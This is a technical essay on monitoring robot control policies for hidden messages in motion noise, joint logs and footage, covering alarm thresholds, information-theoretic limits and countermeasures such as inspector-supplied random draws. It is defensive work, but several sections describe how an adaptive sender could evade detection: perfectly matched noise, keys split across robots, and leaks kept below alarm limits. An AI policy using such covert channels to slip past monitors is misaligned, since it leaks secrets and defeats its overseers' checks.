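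The example may overstate the leak, because it combines a faint signal with a transmission rate that Chang and colleagues achieved using all the added noise. If the inspector has the recovered draws and knows that the message occupies a fifth of the frequency range, 0.1 nat per window corresponds to a message that makes up about 1.4 per cent of the noise variance. In Chang and colleagues' simulated navigation task, a receiver watching by video already had trouble reading messages that made up 8 per cent of the variance.

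Because a CUSUM adds up small differences, it is also sensitive to a drifting baseline. If gear wear raises the average clean score by 0.45 standard deviations, the test will raise a false alarm in about 13 minutes, as it would for a message. Even half that drift stops the total from falling back toward zero, and false alarms then come about once an hour. The inspector should therefore restart the test with a fresh baseline after any known change, and treat a slow rise on many robots at once as probable drift.

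### Matching the rate to the response

The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what the company does when an alarm goes off. Rerunning a test on stored data takes a little computing time, but stopping a robot can hold up a laboratory's work for hours. The limits in this table are invented, and the delays and leaks are calculated from the same 0.1 nat per window and 0.2 bits a second.

| Response to an alarm | False alarms allowed across the fleet | Average delay | Leak by then |
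|---|---|---|---|
| Run a second automatic test | 2,880 a day | 8 minutes | 92 bits |
| Delay the release of that robot's recordings | 100 a day | 13 minutes | 160 bits |
| Ask a person to review them | 10 a day | 17 minutes | 205 bits |
| Stop the robot | 1 every 30 working days | 27 minutes | 320 bits |

The company can use several of these responses in turn. A sensitive test runs all the time, its alarms trigger a stricter test, and that test's alarms go to a person. If each test flags 1 per cent of clean windows and their errors are independent, both will flag only 1 in 10,000 clean windows, or about 29 a day. But a dropped tray could easily set off both tests in the same window, so the second test should use different data or at least measure something different.

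*The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* proposes a similar division for images shared online. One algorithm identifies suspicious channels with few false positives, and another then searches those channels for images with hidden messages, missing as few as possible. The inspector could first use a CUSUM to decide which robots in the fleet to investigate, then search their recordings with a much lower threshold. The second search would produce many false positives, but only among the recordings of a few robots.

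Comparing robots with one another could help with the first step by showing which ones behave unusually. But a robot can behave unusually for innocent reasons, such as an old gearbox, so the inspector should also compare each robot with its own past. In *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, Pevný and Ker examined the equivalent problem for photographs, which differ because people use different cameras and process their pictures differently.

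### What a leak of a few hundred bits is worth

A leak of 160 bits is negligible if the hidden message is a photograph. A one-megabyte photograph contains 8 million bits and would take nearly 1,400 eight-hour shifts to send at 0.2 bits a second. So the inspector has months to detect the leak and can set a very low false-positive rate.

A 128-bit encryption key takes 10 minutes 40 seconds to send, so the 13-minute alarm goes off after the whole key has been sent. To cut the average delay to 10 minutes 40 seconds, the inspector would have to accept almost five false alarms per robot-day. Even that would be too late, because a receiver who lacks only the last 20 bits can try all of the roughly one million possibilities. To keep at least 80 bits secret, the inspector would need the alarm within four minutes and would have to accept about 260 false alarms per robot-day.

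These delays matter most when the receiver can watch the robot live. The tray robot's recordings leave the building only in the evening, so the inspector can test the whole shift before anything gets out. A late alarm is then as useful as an early one, but a short message may not raise an alarm at all. The 128-bit key fills only 64 windows. In the bell-curve example, a test set to allow one false alarm per robot-day would catch the key a little under half the time, and a test set to allow one per fleet-day would catch it less than one time in ten.

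US security officials faced a similar problem with shared computers in the 1980s. The Department of Defense (1985) issued the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* as its standard for judging whether a system was secure enough for classified data. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sets out three rates:

- Above 100 bits a second, a covert channel counts as "high" bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.
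- Below 1 bit a second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 0.1 bits a second, the system should, where possible, be able to record use of the channel so that administrators can check for leaks.

At 0.2 bits a second, one robot's channel would fall between the two lower limits, so it would be acceptable in most settings but should be open to audit. The limits were a compromise, because slowing a channel often slowed the computer for everyone else.

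The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) later acknowledged that no specific policy justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit a second. It recommends setting limits for each application and gives two examples. In one, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of farmland. A channel of 10,000 bits a second could leak 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2 per cent of the collection, and an audit would probably detect such long use, so the guide treats even this rate as tolerable. In the other, a system uses 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits a second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second, at which leaking a key would take longer than the session.

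By the same reasoning, if the tray robot has access to a 128-bit key that changes every shift, the limit should be about 0.004 bits a second, one-fiftieth of the rate Chang and colleagues achieved. The guide also warns that senders may be able to combine channels. If 100 robots split the key between them, each sending two bits, they could finish within a single ten-second window. Running a CUSUM on each robot separately would be almost useless against this, so the inspector would have to pool all the robots' scores for the same moment.

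Reducing the channel's capacity is therefore safer than relying on an alarm when the secret is very short. The guide's methods include removing the shared resource that carries the signal and adding delays or random noise. One of its examples, "fuzzy time", randomises the clock that programs can see, and it slowed the test computer by only 5 to 6 per cent. For the tray robot, the company could keep the key off the robot or add noise to the joint log before releasing it. This noise would not affect the robot's movement, but the footage could still reveal the key.

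### What to do when an alarm goes off

The inspector should first hold back the recordings and save everything needed to repeat the test, including the software versions, clock records and the robot's random draws. The inspector should also commit to the test and its threshold before examining the suspicious window further.

**Repeating the test on fresh data** means having the robot do the same job with the same load and warm-up time. In the fleet example, about one alarm in 100 is true after the first test. Suppose a second test catches 90 per cent of messages and flags 1 per cent of clean recordings. A second alarm then multiplies the odds of a message by 90, which raises its probability from 1 per cent to about 47 per cent. A third alarm raises it to nearly 99 per cent. This works only if the robot is still transmitting and the false alarms have independent causes. A worn gear, for example,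 would set off all three tests. A clean repeat doesn't rule out a message in the original recording, since the robot may have sent one short message and stopped.

**Rule out ordinary causes.** Each has its own signs:

- *Wear* usually affects one joint of one robot. If the inspector loads the same policy onto another robot and the pattern disappears, the original hardware is the likely cause.
- *Resonance* is vibration at an arm's natural frequency, which depends on the load. In a simple mass-and-spring model, 21 per cent more moving mass lowers the frequency by about 9 per cent. A message in a fixed frequency band should stay where it is when the robot carries a heavier tray.
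- *Clock faults* affect every stream that uses the same clock. The inspector can compare the timestamps with an independent clock and look for missing or repeated log entries.
- *Software updates* change many robots on the same date. The inspector can put the old version back on one robot and see whether the pattern goes away.

One of these signs does not prove that the pattern is innocent. A pattern caused by a tampered motor controller would also stay with the original hardware, and an update could install the sender. The inspector should try to reproduce the pattern with trusted parts or software before accepting an innocent explanation.

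The National Computer Security Center describes a related problem in computer audits. Ordinary use of a system can look like use of a covert channel, and an auditor usually cannot tell a real message from noise sent over the same channel.

If the pattern remains unexplained, the inspector can run the randomised comparison described earlier, switching the noise source between the policy's own draws and trusted ones in short blocks. If the signal is 0.1 nat per window and the windows are independent, about 20 minutes of each kind should make the two averages differ by around 3.5 standard errors. The inspector can then check the result with a permutation test that shuffles whole blocks.

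If the pattern disappears with the trusted draws and returns with the robot's own draws, it comes from the policy noise. The cause could still be a faulty random-number generator, so the inspector can next examine the program that produces the draws. If the pattern remains with the trusted draws, the inspector can compare the logged commands with the measured motion. If it appears only in the motion, it probably comes from the motor controller, the mechanics or the sensors. If it is already in the commands, it probably comes from the policy's mean action, software between the policy and the logger, or something in the scene that the policy is reacting to.

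## What an adaptive sender leaves detectable

All the detection rates so far come from senders that did not react to the tests. An adaptive sender knows the tests and adjusts its encoding to them, so trying tests and encodings one at a time would never settle whether detectors can still find its messages. Information theory gives a more general answer because it limits what any test can detect, including tests not yet invented.

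### A limit on every test

In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed judging a hiding scheme by the relative entropy between clean data and data with a message in it. Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, explain that he called a scheme perfectly secure if the two distributions are identical, and ε-secure if their relative entropy is below ε. Here the relative entropy covers whole recordings, so *D* = Σ *P*₀(*x*) log [*P*₀(*x*) / *P*₁(*x*)], with *P*₀ and *P*₁ the probabilities of recording *x* without and with a message. Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, point out that this number limits the best detector that anyone could build. Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, use a form of the limit that amounts to

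detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ √(*D*/2)

with *D* in nats. If the total is 0.01 nat, the right-hand side is about 0.07. A test that flags 10 per cent of clean recordings can then flag at most about 17 per cent of those with a message.

At low false-positive rates, Cachin's own version of the limit is stricter. With *f* for the false-positive rate and *d* for the detection rate, it is

*f* log (*f*/*d*) + (1 − *f*) log [(1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*)] ≤ *D*

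| Total relative entropy | Largest possible gap between the two rates | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nat | 7 points | 3% |
| 0.1 nat | 22 points | 13% |
| 1 nat | 71 points | 65% |

These totals cover everything the inspector tests together. For long recordings, Cachin also offered a looser definition that requires only that the relative entropy per reading shrink towards zero. Wang and Moulin object that the total can still grow without limit, in which case the inspector eventually detects the message almost every time. In the earlier fleet example, a message added 0.1 nat in every ten-second window. To stay at 0.01 nat in total over an eight-hour shift, a sender could add only about 3.5 millionths of a nat per window.

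No filter or neural network can exceed the limit, because processing recordings cannot increase the relative entropy between those with a hidden message and those without. Motors and cameras cannot increase it either, so if a message enters through the policy's commands, the footage cannot contain more evidence of it than a full log of the observations and commands.

### The square-root law

A stronger hidden message can be sent faster but is easier to detect. *Locally Square Distortion and Batch Steganographic Capacity* cites theoretical results suggesting that detectability rises with the square of the number of changes a sender makes, so doubling the changes may double the bits sent but would quadruple the detectability.

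The same thing happens with policy noise. Suppose, as before, that the inspector has recovered the random draws and knows that a message occupies a fifth of the frequency range. If the message makes up a small share *v* of the noise variance over *n* draws, then

relative entropy ≈ *nv*² nats

hidden information ≤ about 0.72*nv* bits

The second line is the theoretical maximum for a receiver who has the key and the same draws. Combining the two lines removes *v*:

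hidden information ≤ about 0.72√(*nD*) bits

A policy running at 50 steps a second makes 1.44 million draws per action dimension in an eight-hour shift. At a total of 0.01 nat, the limit for one dimension is about 87 bits. For the same total over 100 shifts, the limit rises only tenfold, to about 870 bits, or 8.7 bits a shift on average.

This is the square-root law. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) calls it a robust guide when used as a rule of thumb. According to his lecture slides, Ker suggested in 2004, after experiments, that capacity grows more slowly than the cover, conjectured the square root in 2005, and first proved such a law in 2006. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), test results for three image-hiding methods and four detectors closely followed the law. Filler's dissertation proves the law under what he calls very mild assumptions,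 and defines the "root rate" as the number of bits a sender can hide per square root of the cover size. In the policy-noise example, the root rate is about 0.07.

Soltani and colleagues proved a similar law for event streams. In their model, a sender adds packets to someone else's network traffic, and the observer knows how the ordinary packets are timed but cannot tell who sent each one. If ordinary packets arrive at random times, at an average rate λ for a time *T*, the sender can safely add a number of packets proportional to √(λ*T*). If the number added grows faster than that, an observer can eventually detect the sender by counting packets.

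If the tray robot averaged 5,760 events per shift at random times, the count would normally vary by about 76. Under their formula, 11 extra events in one shift would bring the relative entropy to 0.01 nat, as would a total of 107 extra events spread over 100 shifts. Real robot events are probably more regular than that, which should make additions easier to notice.

### When the hidden amount grows faster

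The law assumes that the sender imitates the cover imperfectly. A sender with an exact model of the cover can produce message-carrying data with the same distribution as clean data. The relative entropy between the two is then zero for a recording of any length, and the amount of hidden data can grow in proportion to that length. Wang and Moulin proved this for data made up of independent readings. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes the faster growth to the sender's ability to write the cover itself.

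Even a perfect sender can hide no more bits than the entropy of the cover, so a more predictable robot leaves it less room. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that the hidden bits per item can approach this limit when each item depends on only a fixed number of earlier ones. Suppose the tray robot ordinarily picks one of two angles at random at each of its 5,760 stops in a shift. If both are equally likely, each stop has 1 bit of entropy, and the limit is 5,760 bits. If the robot picks one of them 99 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 465 bits.

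The amount a sender can hide can also grow in proportion to the recording's length if the inspector is unsure of the ordinary noise level. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, studied a sender, a receiver and an observer connected by noisy channels. The safe message length grew with the square root of the number of transmissions when everyone knew the noise levels exactly, but in direct proportion to that number when they knew only the range. An inspector faces the same difficulty with a gearbox whose vibration varies from day to day, and fresh baselines help by narrowing the range.

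The length of a recording only roughly indicates how much it can hide. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) warns that the square-root law is not usable as it stands, because a plain image hides changes much less well than a textured one. Similarly, an hour in which the robot's arm is at rest may offer a sender much less cover than an hour of carrying trays.

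### Who knows the ordinary behaviour better

Neither the sender nor the inspector has an exact model of photographs. In his slides, Ker calls the statistical models of covers "(very) inaccurate", and Barni and colleagues conclude that all practical schemes for digital media are imperfect. A robot policy is different because the program that generates its noise contains the exact formula for the noise's distribution. A sender that controls this program therefore has the exact model that faster growth requires. The inspector can read the same formula, but that does not help if the sender matches the distribution perfectly.

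A trained network may not control the random draws. In many systems, it computes the mean action and the size of the noise, and separate software makes the draws. Any message from the network would then have to be in the mean action. Nobody has a formula for the mean actions of a message-free policy, so the sender would have to guess them, and the inspector would have to estimate them from several independently trained message-free policies. If the inspector instead uses a baseline from the suspect policy that already contains messages, the relative entropy between that baseline and later recordings could be zero.

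A tampered motor controller has to imitate friction, vibration and slack in the gears. It can record its own joint's behavior for months, possibly longer than the inspector has. But it receives only the signals wired to it, and the inspector can install instruments it has no access to.

*The leaky actuator* (Herzberg and Kfir, 2019) and the related paper *The Chatty-Sensor* (2019) prove that, under their assumptions, some sensor and actuator channels cannot be detected efficiently.

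### What favours the inspector

A proof of secrecy protects a sender only if its assumptions hold on the actual robot. A joint's noise changes with load, temperature and wear, so a noise model that fitted last month may not fit today. Any mismatch adds to the relative entropy, and the square-root law applies again.

Different recordings of the same motion must also be physically consistent. Suppose a tampered encoder reports an angle that is 0.2 degrees too high. If the hand is 0.8 metres from that joint, the false reading puts it 2.8 millimetres from its true position. That is slightly more than one pixel in footage where a 4-metre-wide scene fills 1,920 pixels. One frame would not be enough to confirm the error, but the inspector could average many frames taken while the arm is at rest. The sender would have to alter the footage as well to avoid the discrepancy.

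Pooling recordings makes it easier to detect a sender that keeps transmitting. If a message raises a shift's score by one standard deviation, a test of one shift with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent detects it about 9 per cent of the time. Adding up the scores from 30 independent shifts raises the detection rate to over 99 per cent at the same false-positive rate. Pooling would not help with a single short message, and baseline drift remains a problem.

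The inspector can also retest old recordings with better methods. Barni and colleagues show how detection of one image-hiding method, HILL, improved between 2011 and 2018, first through larger sets of hand-designed measurements and then through neural networks. The sender cannot change a stored recording, so its hidden messages have to withstand future tests as well as present ones. Finding a message late does not recover a leaked secret, but it can help the inspector stop the robot from leaking another.

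### Choosing tests as a game

Game theory describes situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. An inspector's equilibrium strategy is often to choose tests at random.

In Gianvecchio and Wang's timing results, first-order entropy caught JitterBug but almost never caught replay, while corrected conditional entropy did the reverse. If the inspector can run only one of these tests each shift and the sender knows which, the sender can choose the channel that the test misses, and the inspector will detect at most 4 per cent of messages. If the inspector picks at random each shift, using first-order entropy 49 per cent of the time and the other test 51 per cent, it will detect just over half of the messages on either channel. A sender that transmitted on four shifts would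 escape all four tests about 6 per cent of the time.

These detection rates come from network traffic, and an inspector with stored recordings could run both tests. Random choice is more useful when the inspector is short of equipment or staff. Suppose a company with 100 robots has five independent encoder loggers and moves them to randomly chosen robots each night. A tampered robot would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting a logger within 60 shifts. *Trends and Challenges in Network Covert Channels Countermeasures* (2021) calls an inspector that changes its rules over time in this way "dynamic".

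Researchers have studied similar contests over images. Dworetzky and Fridrich consider a sender that uses one detector to decide how to spread a message over a batch of images, while the inspector may use a different detector on the whole batch. They express the safe message size as

*P*(*n*) = *cn*^γ

where *n* is the number of images and *c* is a constant. If γ is 0.5, the square-root law holds, and 100 times as many images allow 10 times the message. If γ were 0.7, they would allow 25 times the message. An inspector who relied on the wrong value could therefore greatly underestimate a leak.

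*Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* examines how the message can grow when both sides play their equilibrium strategies. It first tests an extension of the square-root law to senders that favour the parts of an image where changes are hardest to detect. The extension was not accurate enough at realistic image sizes, so the paper instead considers a sender that keeps its detectability below a fixed limit. The law may be similarly inaccurate for one robot shift, even if it correctly predicts how the leak grows over many shifts.

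### How much an undetected sender can leak

ROC curves are poorly suited to adaptive senders, because each curve describes only one encoding. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina and colleagues (2016) proposed a different graph for attacks on physical equipment. The horizontal axis shows the average time between false alarms, and the vertical axis shows how far an undetected attacker can push the equipment off course per unit of time. A better detector has a lower curve, because it limits the attacker to smaller deviations for the same average time between false alarms.

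For hidden messages, the vertical axis could show bits per hour. The following table gives bits per hour for the policy-noise example, with one test per eight-hour shift. A sender counts as undetected if the test catches it on at most half of the shifts. The table uses the limit of 0.72√(*nD*) for one action dimension.

| Average time between false alarms on one robot | False alarms in a fleet of 100 | Most that an undetected sender can leak |
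|---|---|---|
| 10 shifts | 10 a day | 98 bits an hour |
| 100 shifts | 1 a day | 178 bits an hour |
| 1,000 shifts | 1 every 10 days | 236 bits an hour |
| 10,000 shifts | 1 every 100 days | 285 bits an hour |

Even the most lenient test in the table would force a sender to slow to less than half the 720 bits an hour that Chang and colleagues sent from each real robot. But at 98 bits an hour, a sender could still leak 784 bits in an eight-hour shift, enough for six 128-bit encryption keys. To hold a sender below 128 bits a shift, the inspector would have to accept false alarms on about 42 per cent of clean shifts. A cumulative-sum test would not solve this, because the whole shift contains too little evidence.

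The table shows theoretical maximums, and a real receiver may do far worse. Chang and colleagues give a formula for the information in a symbol that a receiver sometimes decodes incorrectly:

*C* = log₂ *M* − *H*₂(*a*) − (1 − *a*) log₂(*M* − 1)

where *M* is the number of possible symbols, *a* is the share decoded correctly, and *H*₂(*a*) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability *a*. In their navigation task, with the message diluted to about 8 per cent of the noise variance, the formula gives about 0.08 bits per symbol, although the theoretical maximum for a receiver with the recovered draws would be over 10 bits. Part of the gap arises because the receiver had only video.

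The table also assumes that the inspector knows the message's frequency band. The limits would be higher if the inspector didn't. A sender with an exact cover model has no such limit at any alarm rate, so the company may also need to give the sender fewer choices.

### Inspector's noise and recomputed actions

The inspector can supply the random draws permanently, not just when recording a baseline. If the policy is otherwise deterministic, its observations and these draws determine its commands, so a sender can't choose the noise to encode a message. The company would have to change the control software and deliver new draws, or a seed to generate them, before each shift. It would also have to keep them secret, because anyone who knew them could predict part of the robot's movement.

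A shared seed keeps any one party from fully controlling the noise. Before the shift, the robot's software picks a seed and gives the inspector a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that commits the software to the seed without revealing it. The inspector then sends a random number, which the software combines with its seed to start its generator, so it can't choose the draws in advance. In the evening the software reveals its seed, and the inspector checks it against the hash and regenerates every draw.

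The inspector can check that the robot used these draws correctly by recomputing the commands with a trusted copy of the policy. Unlike a statistical test, this comparison can expose a single altered command.

Recomputation needs a lot of storage. If the policy receives one uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels at each of 50 steps a second, the images from a shift take up about 217 gigabytes. A fleet of 100 robots would produce nearly 22 terabytes a day. Ordinary video compression would save space, but it alters the images and so might change the recomputed actions.

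The inspector can save computing time by checking a random 1 per cent of steps. A message that altered 300 commands would go undetected about 5 per cent of the time, but one that altered ten would go undetected about 90 per cent of the time. The robot would still have to store all the observations, because the inspector should choose the steps after the shift.

Processors can round differently, so the inspector may have to accept small mismatches, which would give a sender some freedom again. If the inspector accepted any command within ten of the smallest steps of the expected value, each command could take 21 values and carry about 4.4 bits. Using the same processor and fixing the order of calculations would be safer, although the policy might run more slowly. The company could also release the recomputed commands instead of the logged ones.

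Recomputation confirms only that a particular policy, given particular observations and random draws, produced the recorded commands. It therefore misses messages that are encoded in the mean action or that come from objects in the scene or hardware that acts after the command.

### Coarser and delayed recordings

The company can keep the full recordings on site and release only less detailed copies, so that the inspector tests the full version while the receiver gets the coarser one. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi's sender has no secret key and depends on the observer having a noisier view than the receiver. Releasing only coarse copies gives the observer the clearer view instead. A key would still help the receiver, but less information would reach them.

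Rounding the released joint angles to the nearest degree would usually remove a difference of 0.2 degrees. For example, 41.2 and 41.4 both round to 41, but 41.4 and 41.6 round to 41 and 42. If the angles are spread evenly between whole degrees, about one in five pairs that differ by 0.2 degrees would still round to different values, so rounding would slow a message encoded in these differences but not stop it.

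Releasing fewer readings may help less than expected. Where the square-root law applies, keeping one reading in 100 still lets a sender safely hide a message a tenth as long. Honest users who need the missing detail, for example after an accident, could examine the full recording on the company's premises.

Delaying the release lets the inspector pool data from more shifts, and the secret may lose its value before the recording comes out. If an encryption key changes every shift, for example, the company could hold each recording until the next day, when the old key no longer decrypts new data. Someone who had already copied the encrypted data could still use the old key to decrypt it. A delay also inconveniences people who need recent footage, and it has no effect on a receiver who can watch the robot directly.

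### Added noise and filtering

Adding random movement can mask a message, and filtering can remove the frequencies that carry it. Chang and colleagues tested both on their navigation task as attacks by someone trying to suppress the message, though for an inspector they would be defences. Each symbol lasted 12 seconds and carried three bits, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table's bits per hour come from the researchers' capacity formula.

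| Change to the commands | Symbols decoded correctly | Information per hour | Size of the change relative to the original commands | Increase in distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 900 bits | 0% | 0% |
| Noise at 0.83 times the signal | 98.5% | 854 bits | 18% | 0.0% |
| Noise at 1.67 times the signal | 67.0% | 348 bits | 36% | 0.1% |
| Noise at 3.33 times the signal | 24.5% | 23 bits | 72% | 0.3% |
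| Noise at 5 times the signal | 16.5% | 3 bits | 109% | 0.5% |
| Mild filter (order 2) | 22.5% | 17 bits | 36% | 4.3% |
| Strong filter (order 6) | 12.3% | 0 bits | 54% | 12.2% |

Noise at five times the signal's standard deviation nearly eliminated the message and increased the robot's average distance from its goal by only 0.5 per cent. But it changed the commands by more than their usual size. The robot stayed on course because the random changes averaged out over its slow journey. Such large changes could waste energy and wear out the motors.

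Whether noise can block a hidden message without ruining the robot's work depends heavily on the task. In Lunar Lander, noise at only 0.83 times the signal cut the share of successful landings from 79.2 to 6.8 per cent, while the receiver still decoded every message. Lowering a full tray onto a bench may be more like landing a rocket than crossing an open space, so the tray robot might spill its load before the noise blocked the message.

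For a similar drop in decoding, filtering changed the commands less than noise did but harmed navigation more. The researchers had chosen a message band that overlapped the robot's main frequencies, so the filter also removed movement that the robot needed. They assumed that the person filtering knew the secret band. An inspector who didn't know it would have to filter a wider range, which would probably harm navigation even more.

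If the noise must be added to the commands, not just to the released logs, the inspector should generate it from a secret seed. The inspector can then subtract the noise from the logged commands before running tests, which a receiver without the seed cannot do.

A small amount of noise may be enough to disrupt a hidden channel if the sender and receiver have no key. *A square-root law for active wardens* (2011) shows that the number of errors needed grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. A key gives the sender more protection.

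The sender in Chang and colleagues' experiments used the same signal strength and symbol length however much noise the researchers added, so the same defences would probably work less well against a sender that adapted to them. *Trends and Challenges in Network Covert Channels Countermeasures* describes a trade-off that would limit this adaptation, because a sender cannot improve its speed, secrecy or resistance to noise without giving up some of the other two.
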